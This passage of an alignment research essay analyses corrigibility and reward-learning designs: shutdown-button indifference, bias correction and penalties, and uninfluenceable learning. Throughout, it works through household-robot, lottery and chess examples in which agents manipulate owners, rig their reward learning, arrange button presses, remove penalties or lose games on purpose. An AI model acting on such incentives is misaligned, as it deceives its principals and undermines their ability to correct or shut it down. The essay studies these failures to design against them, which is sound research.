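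The other problem is how people react to a button that doesn't work. If somebody presses it and nothing happens, they will try to stop the machine by other means, such as bombs, the example given in the post. The agent plans for these cases, so it has a reason to manipulate people into leaving it alone when the button fails.

### Managing the news

An evidential counterfactual agent counts every case, but its designers adjust the reward so that the event's original probability seems to stay in force. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, studied an agent of this type with a shutdown button. It normally maximises $U_N$ and should switch to a shutdown function $U_S$ if someone presses the button. After taking action $a$ and seeing the button pressed, it gets

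$$U_S+\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid\text{not pressed};a]-\mathbb{E}[U_S\mid\text{pressed};a].$$

This looks like the compensation in Holtman's safety layer, but that layer compares the old and new functions from the agent's actual state. Here the middle term is an average over other ways things could have gone, in which nobody pressed the button. The agent's total expected utility is $\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid\text{not pressed};a]$, which it can raise by choosing which cases end with the button unpressed.

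Suppose a coin toss gives the agent 10 if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the toss is worth 5. If the agent first builds an arm that presses the button after tails, an unpressed button always means heads, so the toss is now worth 10. Soares and colleagues compare this behaviour to evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best news about the world. The philosopher David Lewis criticised that theory as "an irrational policy of managing the news". An agent that couldn't reach its own button might commit to doing damage after bad news, so that people would press the button. It would also want to dismantle anything that pressed the button after good news.

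*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) reproduces the fault in a simulated car factory. The agent normally makes 10 cars, but it can gamble its production, making 20 if it wins and none if it loses. It first builds an arm that will press the button after a loss; building it uses no resources in the simulation. The agent then gambles however poor the odds are.

A lottery example in *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning* shows how the adjustment fails. People will choose whether an AI maximises $u$ or $v$, with even odds. The AI holds a ticket with a one in ten chance of winning. If it wins, it can raise whichever function people chose to 1. If it loses, $u$ is worth 0 and $v$ is worth 0.5. Leaving the choice alone is worth 0.325 to the AI, and forcing people to choose $v$ is worth 0.55, so the designers adjust its reward as if the odds of the choice were still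 even:

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[u\mid\text{people choose }u]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[v\mid\text{people choose }v].$$

The AI now arranges for people to choose $u$ if and only if its ticket wins the lottery. Its adjusted value is $\tfrac12\times1+\tfrac12\times0.5=0.75$, although the ticket is no more likely to win than before.

The manipulation changes the result from $u$ to $v$ in the 45% of cases where people would have chosen $u$ and the ticket loses, and from $v$ to $u$ in the 5% where they would have chosen $v$ and the ticket wins. The adjustment uses only the drop in the probability of $u$ from 0.5 to 0.1, and compensates by counting each winning case five times. If the AI had found a way to make $u$ worth 1 whether or not the ticket won, 0.75 would have been a fair valuation.

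Armstrong also objected that neither design distinguishes an agent that learns what people intend to do with the button, which is presumably fine, from one that changes what they intend. After Jessica Taylor questioned the post's classification of the two designs in the comments, Armstrong corrected it to say that the causal counterfactual is unbiased and uninfluenceable, and the evidential one is neither. This is why the new method deals with bias first.

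### Subtracting the bias

Armstrong sets three conditions for a corrected posterior. First, the agent must not benefit from a biasing action if it will learn nothing more about its reward. Second, it must not benefit from a biasing action if it is about to learn the right reward function for certain. Third, within those limits, the corrected posterior should stay as close as possible to the distribution and structure of the original. The household robot's two value curves, $L$ for acting without further information and $U$ for acting with perfect information, correspond to the first two conditions. With the average belief held at one half, a biasing action can't raise the value above 5 if the robot learns nothing more, or above 5.5 if it is about to learn the right reward function.

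The corrected interim posterior $\hat P'$ starts out equal to the ordinary one, $\hat P$. After each action $a$ and observation $o$, it becomes

$$\hat P'(R\mid h_mao)=\hat P(R\mid h_mao)+\Big[\hat P'(R\mid h_m)-\sum_{o'}P(o'\mid h_ma,\xi)\,\hat P(R\mid h_mao')\Big].$$

The bracketed term is the corrected posterior before the action minus the average raw posterior after it. Armstrong calls this difference the bias and adds it to every raw posterior that could follow the action. The definition of bias used so far has the opposite sign, so under that definition the rule subtracts the bias on the first step. When we average over the observations, the raw terms cancel and leave $\hat P'(R\mid h_m)$, so the corrected posterior has no bias.

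Suppose the household robot drops a hint about dinner, and the owner's reaction will move the raw probability of "cook" from 0.5 to either 0.8 or 0.4, with equal chance. The average is 0.6, so the hint has a bias of 0.1. Subtracting that bias from each posterior gives 0.7 and 0.3, which average 0.5. The owner's reaction still makes the same difference to the posterior, but the robot gains nothing from having biased it.

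The correction does not change the agent's beliefs about the world, so it still bets sensibly. This is an advantage over both counterfactual designs, which lead the agent to act as if some events were much more or less likely than they are.

### When subtraction gives impossible probabilities

Plain subtraction fails for the leading question. The raw posteriors are 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, and the bias is 0.4. Subtracting gives 0.6 and $-0.4$, but a probability can't be negative. Armstrong calls a bias small if every corrected posterior is still a valid distribution, and large otherwise. A numerically larger bias can therefore count as small. Setting the switch to "cook" has a bias of 0.5, but it leads to only one raw posterior, which subtraction moves from 1 to 0.5.

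For a large bias, Armstrong replaces subtraction with the nearest valid alternative. Let $q$ be a raw posterior that might follow the action, $p(q)$ its probability, and $b$ the bracketed correction. The method looks for new posteriors $\tau(q)$ that minimise

$$\sum_q p(q)\,\big\lVert\tau(q)-(q+b)\big\rVert^2$$

subject to two constraints: the average $\sum_q p(q)\,\tau(q)$ must equal $\hat P'(\cdot\mid h_m)$, and every $\tau(q)$ must be a probability distribution over the candidates. The distance is the ordinary Euclidean one, with one coordinate for each candidate. A solution always exists, because leaving the posterior where it was satisfies both constraints, and it is unique because the objective is strictly convex. Since the first constraint already fixes the average shift at $b$, minimising the squared distance from the raw posteriors themselves gives the same answer.

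For the leading question, let $x$ and $y$ be the corrected probabilities of "cook" after the answers "cook" and "tidy", respectively. The correction minimises $0.9(x-0.6)^2+0.1(y+0.4)^2$ subject to $0.9x+0.1y=0.5$, with both numbers between 0 and 1. (The Euclidean distance doubles the objective, which doesn't affect the answer.) The best allowed $y$ is 0, the value nearest to $-0.4$, and the constraint then gives $x=5/9$.

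| What the robot does first | Raw posterior for "cook" | Corrected posterior | Value to the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 | 5 |
| Asks the plain question | 1 or 0, half each | 1 or 0 | 5.4 |
| Asks the leading question | 1 (90%) or 0 (10%) | 5/9 or 0 | 5.0 |
| Sets the switch to "cook" | 1 | 1/2 | 5 |
| Sets the switch to "tidy" | 0 | 1/2 | 5 |

The leading question is worth $0.9\times\tfrac{50}{9}+0.1\times1-0.1=5.0$, so the robot asks the plain one. More generally, a question that gets the answer "cook" with probability $p$ of at least one half is worth $5.9-p$ to the corrected robot, so a more leading question is worth less.

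These are the same posteriors, 5/9 and 0, that a Bayesian robot would reach if it understood the leading question. The results match because, in the running example, everyone who wants cooking says so. If nine in ten owners instead answered "cook" whatever they wanted, the answer would carry no information, and a Bayesian would stay at one half. The correction would still give 5/9 and 0, because it uses only the raw posteriors and their probabilities. The robot would then tidy for everyone who said "tidy", half of whom wanted cooking. The correction stops a robot from gaining on average by leading its owner, but it doesn't account for how informative the owner's answer is.

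The correction removes most of the gain from the lottery trick. In Armstrong's example with a one-in-a-million ticket, the corrected agent is still almost exactly undecided between its two functions after a loss. We can also apply the correction to the one-in-ten ticket. If the AI wins, it is certain of $u$, and if it loses, it gives $u$ a probability of 4/9 and $v$ a probability of 5/9. The trick is now worth $0.1\times1+0.9\times\tfrac59\times0.5=0.35$, down from 0.75 but still slightly more than the 0.325 for leaving the choice alone. The AI gains the extra 0.025 by giving $v$ a higher probability after a loss, when only $v$ is worth anything. The correction doesn't remove this kind of influence because it involves no bias.

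The constraints also prevent a corrected posterior from moving once it reaches 0 or 1, because probabilities can average 1 only if they all equal 1, and likewise for 0. The starting value therefore matters. Taylor asked in the comments whether, in the shutdown problem, the interim posterior could be 100% for the normal function until someone presses the button. With that choice, the constrained agent would stay certain of its normal function after the press and ignore the button. Armstrong answered that the interim posterior should be the probability of each command under a fixed default policy. An agent that follows the default policy then needs no correction. If the agent departs from that policy, the correction shifts its posterior back by the expected change.

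### Allowing negative weights

Armstrong also considers always applying the simple subtraction, even when it makes some of the weights $P'(R)$ negative. The agent can still maximise $\sum_R P'(R)\,R$, but the method no longer satisfies the condition about perfect information.

For the household robot, the answer "cook" to the leading question now gives weights of 0.6 and 0.4, so cooking is worth 6. The answer "tidy" gives weights of $-0.4$ and 1.4. Cooking then counts as a loss of 4 and tidying brings 1.4. The leading question is worth

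$$0.9\times6+0.1\times1.4-0.1=5.44,$$

slightly more than the 5.4 for the plain question. Before the cost of asking, this is 5.54, although a robot that starts at even odds should never expect more than 5.5, its value with perfect information. The extra comes from the 1.4, since no honest belief could make tidying worth more than 1. A less heavy-handed question would pay better still. One that got "cook" 70% of the time would be worth 5.86. So this version brings back a reason to bias, and the robot would no longer choose the plain question.

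Armstrong and colleagues use the same idea in an appendix to the 2020 paper to make any biased learning process unbiased by algebra. They work with reward functions instead of probabilities. Every unfinished history has an expected reward function, which is the average of what the agent would learn by following a default policy from there. For each action, they take the corrected expected function before the action and subtract the average of the raw expected functions after it. The difference, $T(h_ma)$, is a reward function, and they add it to every function the agent might learn after that action. They repeat this from the first step to the last, so that no choice of action ever changes the expected function.

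In their example, action $a$ makes $R$ the reward function for certain, while action $a'$ leads to an observation that makes it $R$ or $R'$ with equal probability. The default policy is to take $a$, so the expected reward function starts at $R$. Taking $a'$ would change it to $\tfrac12R+\tfrac12R'$, so the correction is $T=\tfrac12R-\tfrac12R'$. Where the agent would have learned $R$, it now learns $\tfrac32R-\tfrac12R'$, and where it would have learned $R'$, it learns $\tfrac12R+\tfrac12R'$. The first is not an ordinary mixture of the candidates, because its negative weight on $R'$ rewards the agent for doing badly by $R'$.

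Suppose that $R$ is "tidy" and $R'$ is "cook", so that $a$ locks the household robot's switch at "tidy" and $a'$ lets its owner decide. Under the least-squares correction, the robot would start out certain of "tidy" and would tidy even for an owner who had just asked for dinner. Under the algebraic method, if the robot hears "cook", it gives the two functions equal weight and cooks. If it hears "tidy", it tidies, but it would also accept some loss to prevent dinner from being cooked. The algebraic method therefore lets the agent keep learning where the constrained least-squares method does not, but it can give the agent goals that no candidate reward function supports.

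Both methods also carry over any bias in the default policy. If the default policy asked the leading question, the expected probability of "cook" would start at 0.9, so the leading question would count as unbiased and keep its original value of 9.0. For their own gridworld experiments, Armstrong and colleagues used counterfactual learning, in which the agent tries to find out what it would have learned under the default policy.

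### Accumulated bias

A corrected agent may pursue something other than what its learning process currently indicates. If the household robot sets its own switch to "tidy", the raw posterior for "cook" falls to 0 but the corrected one stays at one half, so the robot cooks even though the switch is set to "tidy". This is what the designers wanted if the robot moved the switch for its own reasons. But suppose owners give orders by telling the robot to set its switch, the learning rule depends only on the switch, and the default policy is to leave it alone. If the robot then obeys an order, the correction cancels the effect on the posterior because the robot's own action caused it.

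Armstrong acknowledges that accumulated bias can leave the agent with a different reward function from the one people want it to follow, and gives two replies. The first is that this mismatch will typically discourage the agent from biasing its learning, because it tends to earn more reward when people agree with its reward function. That depends on whether people can help or obstruct the agent. An owner who locks the kitchen whenever the switch is set to "tidy" gives the robot a good reason not to set it there. If nobody checks, the robot loses nothing by choosing "tidy", and its value in the table above is 5 either way.

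The other reply is that an agent that later manipulates people into agreeing with it is, on average, only undoing the manipulation that caused the disagreement. The arithmetic supports this in some cases. Suppose the robot has set its switch to "tidy", then asks the plain question, and the answer overrides the switch. The raw posterior for "cook" rises from 0 to an average of one half, which exactly reverses the earlier bias. The corrected and raw posteriors are now equal, so the robot does what its owner said.

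This doesn't always hold when the agent tries to change what people appear to want. Suppose that the robot can't ask, and that the stove works only while the switch reads "cook". The robot's corrected posterior is one half, and at one half it wants to cook, so it moves the switch from "tidy" to "cook". Undoing the first manipulation would have meant returning the switch to undecided. An agent has no particular reason to make people's apparent wishes match its own posterior. It benefits when people permit the job that its posterior favours, and getting that permission can push their apparent wishes well past where they started.

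Armstrong was less confident about this in the comments than in the post. Asked about the shutdown button, Armstrong was not completely sure what several actions with large changes of probability would lead to, and wrote that they would lead to nothing in expectation but perhaps to something in fact. In the post, Armstrong promised readers who still found accumulated bias unsatisfactory a follow-up in which the agent would be penalized for biasing actions.

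## Immediate penalties for actions that shift the posterior

An immediate bias penalty lowers the agent's reward at the step where it takes a biasing action, but does not change the agent's beliefs. A penalised agent should therefore avoid bias, whereas the corrected agent is indifferent to it. Armstrong promised a follow-up on penalising bias, but none of the more than one hundred posts listed under the index *New(ish) AI control ideas* has a matching title.

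*All the indifference designs*, a catalogue of related proposals, describes the penalty in a few lines. A button determines which of two reward functions an agent will follow. The agent starts with an estimate of how likely someone is to press the button, and its actions can change that estimate, so the designers penalise the agent for large changes. The post credits the penalty to the poster for Armstrong and Leike's 2016 workshop paper and gives no formula. We can derive one from the definition of bias, then calculate how large the penalty must be and identify where it fails. These derivations, including all the penalty calculations for the household robot and the gridworld, do not come from Armstrong's posts.

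### The penalty at each step

Before each action, the agent lists the observations that might follow and the interim posterior each would produce. It averages these posteriors, weighting each by its probability, and measures how far the average lies from its present posterior. The agent then loses a fixed multiple $\lambda$ of that distance:

$$\text{penalty}(h_m,a)=\lambda\,D\Big(\sum_oP(o\mid h_ma,\xi)\,\hat P(\cdot\mid h_mao),\;\hat P(\cdot\mid h_m)\Big).$$

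With two candidate reward functions, the distance $D$ can be the size of the bias, $|B|$. With more candidates, we can add up the sizes of their biases and halve the total, so that moving a tenth of the probability from one candidate to another counts as 0.1.

The agent must average the posteriors before it measures the distance. The household robot's plain question moves its posterior by one half whichever answer it gets, but the two movements cancel in the average, so the penalty is zero. If the designers instead penalised the movement after each answer, with $\lambda=10$, the plain question would be worth $5.4-5=0.4$. The robot would then do better by cooking without asking, which gives a reward of 5.

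### How large the multiple must be

Setting the switch to "cook" brings the robot 10 and shifts its posterior by one half, so with the penalty it is worth $10-\lambda/2$. The plain question is still worth 5.4. The robot therefore prefers the question only if

$$10-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}<5.4,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad\lambda>9.2.$$

The leading question is worth $9.0-0.4\lambda$, which is less than 5.4 when $\lambda$ is above 9. If $\lambda$ is below 9.2, the penalty doesn't change what the robot does. At $\lambda=5$, for example, setting the switch is worth 7.5 and is still the best option, so the robot cheats as before but gets a lower score.

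*Rigged reward learning* identifies the incentive to bias with the shape of the value curve $L$, so the curve's steepest slope limits how large $\lambda$ needs to be. If an action is certain to move the posterior from $q$ to $q'$, the robot gains $L(q')-L(q)$, which is at most the steepest slope times the distance moved. For the household robot, the steepest slope is 10, which is how fast $L$ rises wherever cooking is the better job. With $\lambda=10$, no shift of this kind is better than doing nothing. The threshold is slightly lower, at 9.2, because the robot can also ask the plain question, which is better than doing nothing.

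At any point, the slope is the difference between the best plan's scores under "cook" and "tidy". It cannot exceed the gap between the highest and lowest possible rewards. Designers who know only that every reward lies between 0 and 10 can therefore set $\lambda$ to 10 without working out the curve.

A similar limit applies to actions that bring information as well as bias. The least-squares correction moved the leading question's posteriors from 1 and 0 to 5/9 and 0. The average movement was 0.4, the same size as the bias, so the correction can have lowered the question's value by at most $10\times0.4=4$. With $\lambda=10$, the penalty is exactly 4, so it removes at least as much value as the correction did. Here the two reductions are equal, and both methods give the leading question a value of 5.0. Both also give setting the switch to "cook" a value of 5. But the corrected robot values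 setting it to "tidy" at 5, while the penalised robot values it at $1-5=-4$.

The multiple has to grow with the rewards at stake. Suppose a single answer settles the robot's job for a week. Setting the switch to "cook" would then bring 70 before the penalty, while the plain question would be worth $7\times5.5-0.1=38.4$, so $\lambda$ would have to exceed 63.2. With $\lambda=10$, the robot would accept a penalty of 5 to gain more than 30. A multiple can also become too small if the robot gets better at its job. If it learns a recipe worth 12, the plain question is worth 6.4 and the switch is worth $12-\lambda/2$, which is 7 at $\lambda=10$, so the robot sets the switch.

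Because *All the indifference designs* refers to large changes, designers might prefer a penalty that is light for small ones, such as $\kappa B^2$ for some constant $\kappa$. With such a penalty, the robot always gains from some bias. Suppose it can choose how leading its question is, and a question with a bias of $b$ towards "cook" is worth $5.4+9b-\kappa b^2$. With $\kappa=100$, the best question gets the answer "cook" 54.5% of the time. The robot could also divide a large push into small ones. A single hint that moved its posterior by 0.4 would incur a penalty of 16, but ten hints that moved it by 0.04 each would incur a total of only 1.6. A penalty proportional to $|B|$ would be the same either way.

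### Signed and absolute penalties

The designers could also use a signed penalty, $\lambda B$, where $B$ is the bias towards the more rewarding function. The robot would then lose reward for shifting its posterior towards "cook" and gain reward for shifting it towards "tidy". The table compares the two versions at $\lambda=10$.

| What the robot does first | No penalty | Signed penalty | Absolute penalty |
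|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Asks the plain question | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Asks the leading question | 9.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Sets the switch to "cook" | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Sets the switch to "tidy" | 1 | 6 | −4 |

With the signed penalty, the robot sets its switch to "tidy". Changing the multiple $\lambda$ doesn't help, because the two switch settings are worth $10-\lambda/2$ and $1+\lambda/2$, which average 5.5 for every $\lambda$. At least one is always worth 5.5 or more, so the robot never prefers the plain question, which is worth 5.4.

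Over a whole episode, signed penalties *telescope*, meaning that the intermediate terms cancel. Let $q_t$ be the interim posterior for "cook" after step $t$. The bias at each step is the expected value of $q_{t+1}-q_t$, so the expected total penalty is

$$\lambda\,\mathbb E\big[(q_1-q_0)+(q_2-q_1)+\dots+(q_n-q_{n-1})\big]=\lambda\,\big(\mathbb E[q_n]-q_0\big).$$

The intermediate posteriors cancel, leaving only the starting and final ones. The starting posterior is fixed, so a signed penalty affects the agent's choices in the same way as subtracting $\lambda q_n$ from its reward at the end of the episode. At $\lambda=9$ this is the weaker compensatory reward, except that every value is higher by 4.5. The cancellation assumes that the agent weights early and late rewards equally, as the value formula does.

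If the learning process is unbiased, the total is zero under every policy. Armstrong and colleagues describe the same property by saying that the expected reward function in such a process is a martingale, meaning its expected next value always equals its present value.

An absolute penalty doesn't telescope. Suppose the robot makes a remark about dinner that is certain to move its posterior from 0.5 to 0.9, then a remark about the muddy floor that moves it back to 0.5. With $\lambda=10$, the signed penalties are 4 and $-4$, so the robot loses nothing. The absolute penalties are 4 and 4, so it loses 8 even though its posterior ends where it began.

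This makes an absolute penalty poorly suited to an agent that should correct its mistakes. Once the dinner remark has raised its posterior to 0.9, the robot expects a reward of 9 from cooking. Mentioning the floor would lower that to 5. The signed penalty would add 4, so the robot would be indifferent between correcting the first remark and leaving it uncorrected. The absolute penalty would subtract 4, leaving $5-4=1$, so the robot would say nothing. It would also say nothing if a guest's joke had caused the first shift, even though the robot would not have been penalized for that shift.

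However, the robot can easily exploit signed penalties if the designers credit each job according to the interim posterior at the time. It could raise its posterior to 0.9, cook for a credit of 9, then lower the posterior again and recover the penalty. It would keep all 9, compared with 5 for cooking without the two remarks. Absolute penalties would reduce the 9 to 1.

### Choosing the reference

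All these calculations measure bias from an interim posterior of one half, which the designers choose. *Reward/value learning for reinforcement learning* notes that some learning algorithms have no interim posterior, so their designers would have to add one before applying a penalty.

If the reference depended on the agent's own plans, the agent would never incur a penalty. When the robot plans to set its switch to "cook", its interim posterior is already 1, and setting the switch does not change it.

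*All the indifference designs* also offers the options of keeping the reference fixed from the start or updating it on observations but not on the agent's own actions. One way to separate observations from actions is to use the expectation under a default policy from the current history onwards, as the algebraic correction does.

The choice of reference can reverse the effect of the penalty, as in the gridworld where both parents would say "doctor" and the agent knows it. Without a penalty, going straight to the money is worth 4.9 and asking the father first is worth 0.7. If the reference for "banker" stays at one half until a parent answers, asking has a bias of $-1/2$. An absolute penalty then lowers the value of asking to $0.7-\lambda/2$ and leaves the value of going straight to the money at 4.9, so the agent has even more reason not to ask.

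Now suppose the default policy is to walk to the mother and ask. She would say "doctor", so the reference for "banker" is zero from the start. Asking either parent keeps it at zero. Taking the money without asking ends the episode with a posterior of one half, so that step has a bias of $+1/2$ and the plan is worth $4.9-\lambda/2$. If $\lambda$ is above 8.4, the agent asks its father and fetches the stethoscope.

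The same default policy doesn't help in the version where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The reference for "banker" is now 1, so the agent's pointless walk to the mother incurs no penalty and is still worth 9.5. Going straight to the money would leave the posterior at one half, so the penalty reduces the value of that plan to $4.9-\lambda/2$. The agent therefore still sacrifices reward with certainty, whatever the multiple $\lambda$. The penalty changes the agent's reward but leaves its learning rule as biased as before, and the guarantee in Proposition 6 covers only agents with an unbiased rule.

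Like the two corrections, the penalty carries over any bias in the default policy, and it also lowers the value of honest questions. If the household robot's default were to ask the leading question, the plain question would have a bias of $-0.4$ and a value of only 1.4 at $\lambda=10$.

In the comments on *Reward function learning*, Armstrong suggested that counterfactual learning, a related method, could use as its default the policy of an agent that learns about its reward but doesn't try to maximise it. The higher score for dinner would give such an agent no reason to favour "cook". Armstrong added that the challenge is to define this pure learning agent.

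Designers of side-effect penalties face a similar choice. These penalties discourage an agent from making changes that its task doesn't require, such as breaking a vase on its way to a door. The designers must choose a baseline state of the world to compare with the result of the agent's actions. If they use the world as it was at the start, the agent loses reward for changes that other people make, so it has a reason to prevent them. They could instead use the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted. But if the agent earns a reward by rescuing a vase from the end of a conveyor belt, it then has a reason to put the vase back, because the vase would have broken without it. The designers can avoid this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, because the rescued vase is then part of the next baseline.

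The household robot would have similar motives. Suppose its owner leaves a note asking for tidying, which moves the robot's posterior to zero. With a reference fixed at one half and $\lambda=10$, the robot loses 5 at every step that its posterior stays at zero, so it has a reason to get the owner to withdraw the note. If the reference is what the robot would have learned by following the default policy from the start, a robot that has helped its owner think of a good reason to want dinner has a motive to talk the owner out of it. A reference that starts from the present history removes both motives, because the robot is penalized once for each shift and the next shift is measured from the new posterior. But this reference also treats accidental bias as the new starting point, which is why the absolute penalty discouraged the robot from correcting its remark about dinner.

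### Errors in the forecast

The penalty depends on the robot's forecast of people's responses. If the robot wrongly predicts that the leading question gets "cook" half the time, it calculates no penalty, but it also expects no gain from the bias. It therefore values the two questions equally and may ask the leading one by accident.

A robot that forecasts better than the program calculating its penalty can exploit the difference. Suppose the robot knows that the leading question gets "cook" 90% of the time, but the program predicts 85%. With $\lambda=10$, the penalty is 3.5 instead of 4, so the leading question is worth 5.5 and the robot prefers it to the plain one. Doubling $\lambda$ would make the penalty 7 and leave the question worth 2.0. A larger $\lambda$ tolerates larger prediction errors, but it also increases the penalty on any honest question that happens to be slightly unbalanced.

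Designers would struggle to detect small biases from the robot's record. They could learn almost nothing about the average from one answer, because even an unbiased question moves the posterior to 0 or 1. They would need about ten thousand answers to distinguish a question that gets "cook" 51% of the time from one that gets it 50%, and the owners would have to be similar enough for the average to be meaningful.

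The agent might also try to remove the penalty. A reader of *All the indifference designs* asked which of the methods an AI would leave in place if it could remove them by pressing a button. At $\lambda=10$, the penalised household robot expects 5.4, but without the penalty it could set its switch and get 10. If it counts the reward it will actually receive, it would give up as much as 4.6 to press such a button. It has no such motive if it judges the future by its present reward function, which includes the penalty. The penalty gives a stronger reason for tampering than full compensation does, because an agent with full compensation would neither gain nor lose by deleting it.

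### Useful questions that shift the posterior

Unlike Everitt and Hutter's restriction, a penalty can let an agent accept a small bias in exchange for a lot of information. If the only available question gets the answer "cook" 51% of the time, asking it is worth 5.39 at $\lambda=10$, so the robot asks it instead of cooking without asking. *Reward function learning* suggests that designers might accept a little rigging in exchange for other good qualities, and calls for more research on measuring and controlling it. Armstrong and colleagues similarly ask whether there are "almost unriggable" processes that would be easier to specify and to modify while the agent is running. They expect that any process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable.

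However, an absolute penalty doesn't deter small biases equally in both directions. A bias towards "cook" increases the reward the robot expects, which offsets most of the penalty. A bias towards "tidy" reduces the expected reward, and the penalty is subtracted on top of that. At $\lambda=10$, a question that gets "cook" with probability $0.5+b$ is worth $5.4-b$ when $b$ is positive and $5.4-19|b|$ when it is negative. If the robot had only one question available, it would ask a question that got "cook" 89% of the time. If the question got "cook" 47% of the time, the robot would cook without asking, even though that question is much less biased.

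The penalty is also the same whether the robot misleads people or informs them. Suppose the robot knows that guests are coming at seven and the owner has forgotten. If the robot mentions the guests when it asks what to do, 80% of owners ask for dinner, compared with 50% otherwise. After the penalty of 3 for this 30-point shift, asking with the reminder is worth 5.1, while the plain question is worth 5.4. So the robot doesn't mention the guests, and 30 in every 100 owners get a tidy house when they would have asked for dinner if they had remembered.

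The designers could change the default policy so that the robot tells its owner about expected guests. The reference would then be 0.8, and the robot would instead be penalized for asking without mentioning the guests. But the designers would then have to decide in advance which facts a fair question includes. In the comments on *Reward function learning*, Armstrong argued that when an AI asks people about their preferences, it learns about them, they learn about themselves, and they form preferences they didn't have before. He saw no clean way to separate these effects, and no clear concept of manipulation that would distinguish it from helping people sort out what they want. A penalty on the total shift discourages all three effects together.

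Influence that leaves the expected posterior unchanged incurs no penalty, so tossing a coin to set the switch is still worth 5.5. Whether an action counts as bias can depend on its timing. Suppose the oven is broken on half of all days, making cooking worthless on those days. If the robot checks the oven and then sets its switch to "cook" if it works or "tidy" if it doesn't, it shifts its posterior by one half either way and incurs a penalty of 5 at $\lambda=10$. If it instead wires the switch to the oven before checking, so that the oven's condition sets the switch, its expected posterior is still one half at that point and it incurs no penalty. This plan is worth 5.5, compared with 2.9 for asking the owner the plain question.

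## Influence that leaves the expected posterior unchanged

By Proposition 6, an agent with an unbiased learning process never sacrifices reward with certainty. *Reward function learning* adds that Q-learning can train such an agent, because its interim posterior credits each step correctly on average. But the agent can still choose how its reward function gets settled, as long as it doesn't change the odds, and people can lose more from this than from bias.

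### Settling the reward by a coin toss

The household robot can let a fair coin set its switch. The toss is worth 5.5 to the robot, compared with 5.4 for asking the plain question, and incurs no bias penalty. The least-squares correction also leaves the value at 5.5, because there is no bias to correct. Even Everitt and Hutter's restriction would permit the toss, since the switch ends up at "cook" with exactly its prior probability.

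The coin toss serves owners badly. The result doesn't depend on what they want, so the robot cooks for an owner who wants cooking in a quarter of homes, and tidies for an owner who wants tidying in another quarter. Scored by what owners want, the toss is worth $\tfrac14\times10+\tfrac14\times1=2.75$, while the plain question is worth 5.4. Setting the switch to "cook", which has a bias of one half, is worth 5, because the robot then does the more valuable job for everyone who wants it.

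*Uninfluenceable learning agents* attributes this kind of behaviour to real learning that is slow or incomplete. If asking lost the robot no reward and always got an answer, the question and the coin would both be worth 5.5. But if asking still lost no reward and one owner in five didn't answer, leaving the robot at even odds, the question would be worth only $0.8\times5.5+0.2\times5=5.4$, and the robot would again prefer the coin. In the post's example, an agent can wait for a person to confirm the right reward function or pick one at random. The learning process is uninfluenceable if its rule counts only the person's answer, but the agent can influence what it learns if the rule also counts the random pick.

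A person who answers at random can have the same effect as a coin flip. *Reward function learning* describes a robot in a house with an adult, who has a preference between cooking and washing, and an infant, who answers at random. The robot accepts the first answer it gets from either. As far as it knows, both are equally likely to say "cook", so the process is unbiased, and the robot will ask the infant if the infant is nearer. The process stays unbiased only while the robot is equally ignorant about both answers. If it overheard the adult asking for washing, it could raise the chance of "cook" from zero to one half by going to the infant instead.

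### Losing at chess on purpose

An agent can also reverse what it learns without any bias, as Armstrong and colleagues show with a game of chess. If a coin lands heads, the agent plays white and gets the reward function $R_W$, which gives 1 if white wins and 0 otherwise. If tails, it plays black and gets $R_B=1-R_W$. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions but not the colours.

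The agent gets $R_W$ on heads without the swap and on tails with it. Both outcomes have probability one half, so the swap has no bias. But a swapped agent gets its reward when its opponent wins, and losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one. Suppose the agent can win 60% of its games when it tries to win, and lose 99% when it tries to lose. Ignoring draws, the swap raises its expected reward from 0.6 to 0.99, but the agent then wins only 1% of its games, although the designers wanted it to win.

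Penalising every movement of the posterior, including movements that cancel out on average, wouldn't help. The toss moves the posterior by one half whether or not the agent has swapped the functions, so both plans would receive the same penalty. The plans differ in the probability of $R_W$ in a world where the coin is going to land heads, which is 1 if the agent leaves the functions alone and 0 if it swaps them. An uninfluenceable process would give $R_W$ the same probability in that world under either plan.

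### Theorem 4

The chess agent can influence its learning, but Theorem 4 in the same paper shows that every unbiased learning process has an uninfluenceable counterpart. If the original process has a prior $\xi$, the counterpart has a prior $\xi'$ over a possibly different set of environments. The two priors give every observation the same probability after every history and action, and the two processes have the same average reward function, $\sum_R P(R\mid h_n)R$, after every complete history. The new set of environments can always be the set of all *deterministic* ones, in which the agent's actions completely determine what it observes.

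The proof builds the second process from the first. In an unbiased process, every unfinished history $h$ has an expected reward function $e(h)$ that doesn't depend on the agent's plans. An action $a$ followed by an observation $o$ changes it by

$$\tau(hao)=e(hao)-e(h),$$

and these changes average to zero over the possible observations. A deterministic environment specifies what the agent would observe after every possible sequence of actions, including those it never takes. Armstrong and colleagues assign each such environment the starting function $e(h_0)$ plus the changes $\tau$ for all those sequences. They choose the prior so that what the agent would observe after one choice of action tells it nothing about what it would have observed after another. Once the agent has acted, it knows the changes along the path it took, and these add up to $e(h_n)-e(h_0)$. The changes along the other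 paths still average to zero. The agent therefore expects the function $e(h_n)$, as it did in the original process.

The construction works because deterministic environments far outnumber complete histories. With two actions, two observations and two steps, there are 64 deterministic environments but 16 complete histories, which leaves plenty of freedom in assigning a reward function to each environment.

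In the career example where all four combinations of the parents' answers are equally likely, the expected reward function starts at $\tfrac12R_B+\tfrac12R_D$, where $R_B$ is the banker function and $R_D$ the doctor function. Hearing "banker" from either parent changes it by $\tfrac12(R_B-R_D)$, and hearing "doctor" changes it by the opposite amount. Adding both parents' changes gives a function for each world.

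| What the parents would say | Reward function in the new process |
|---|---|
| Both "banker" | $\tfrac32R_B-\tfrac12R_D$ |
| One "banker", one "doctor" | $\tfrac12R_B+\tfrac12R_D$ |
| Both "doctor" | $\tfrac32R_D-\tfrac12R_B$ |

If the mother says "banker", the child is equally likely to be in the world where both parents would say "banker" and the world where the father would disagree. The average of the reward functions for those two worlds is $R_B$, which is what the child learned in the original process.

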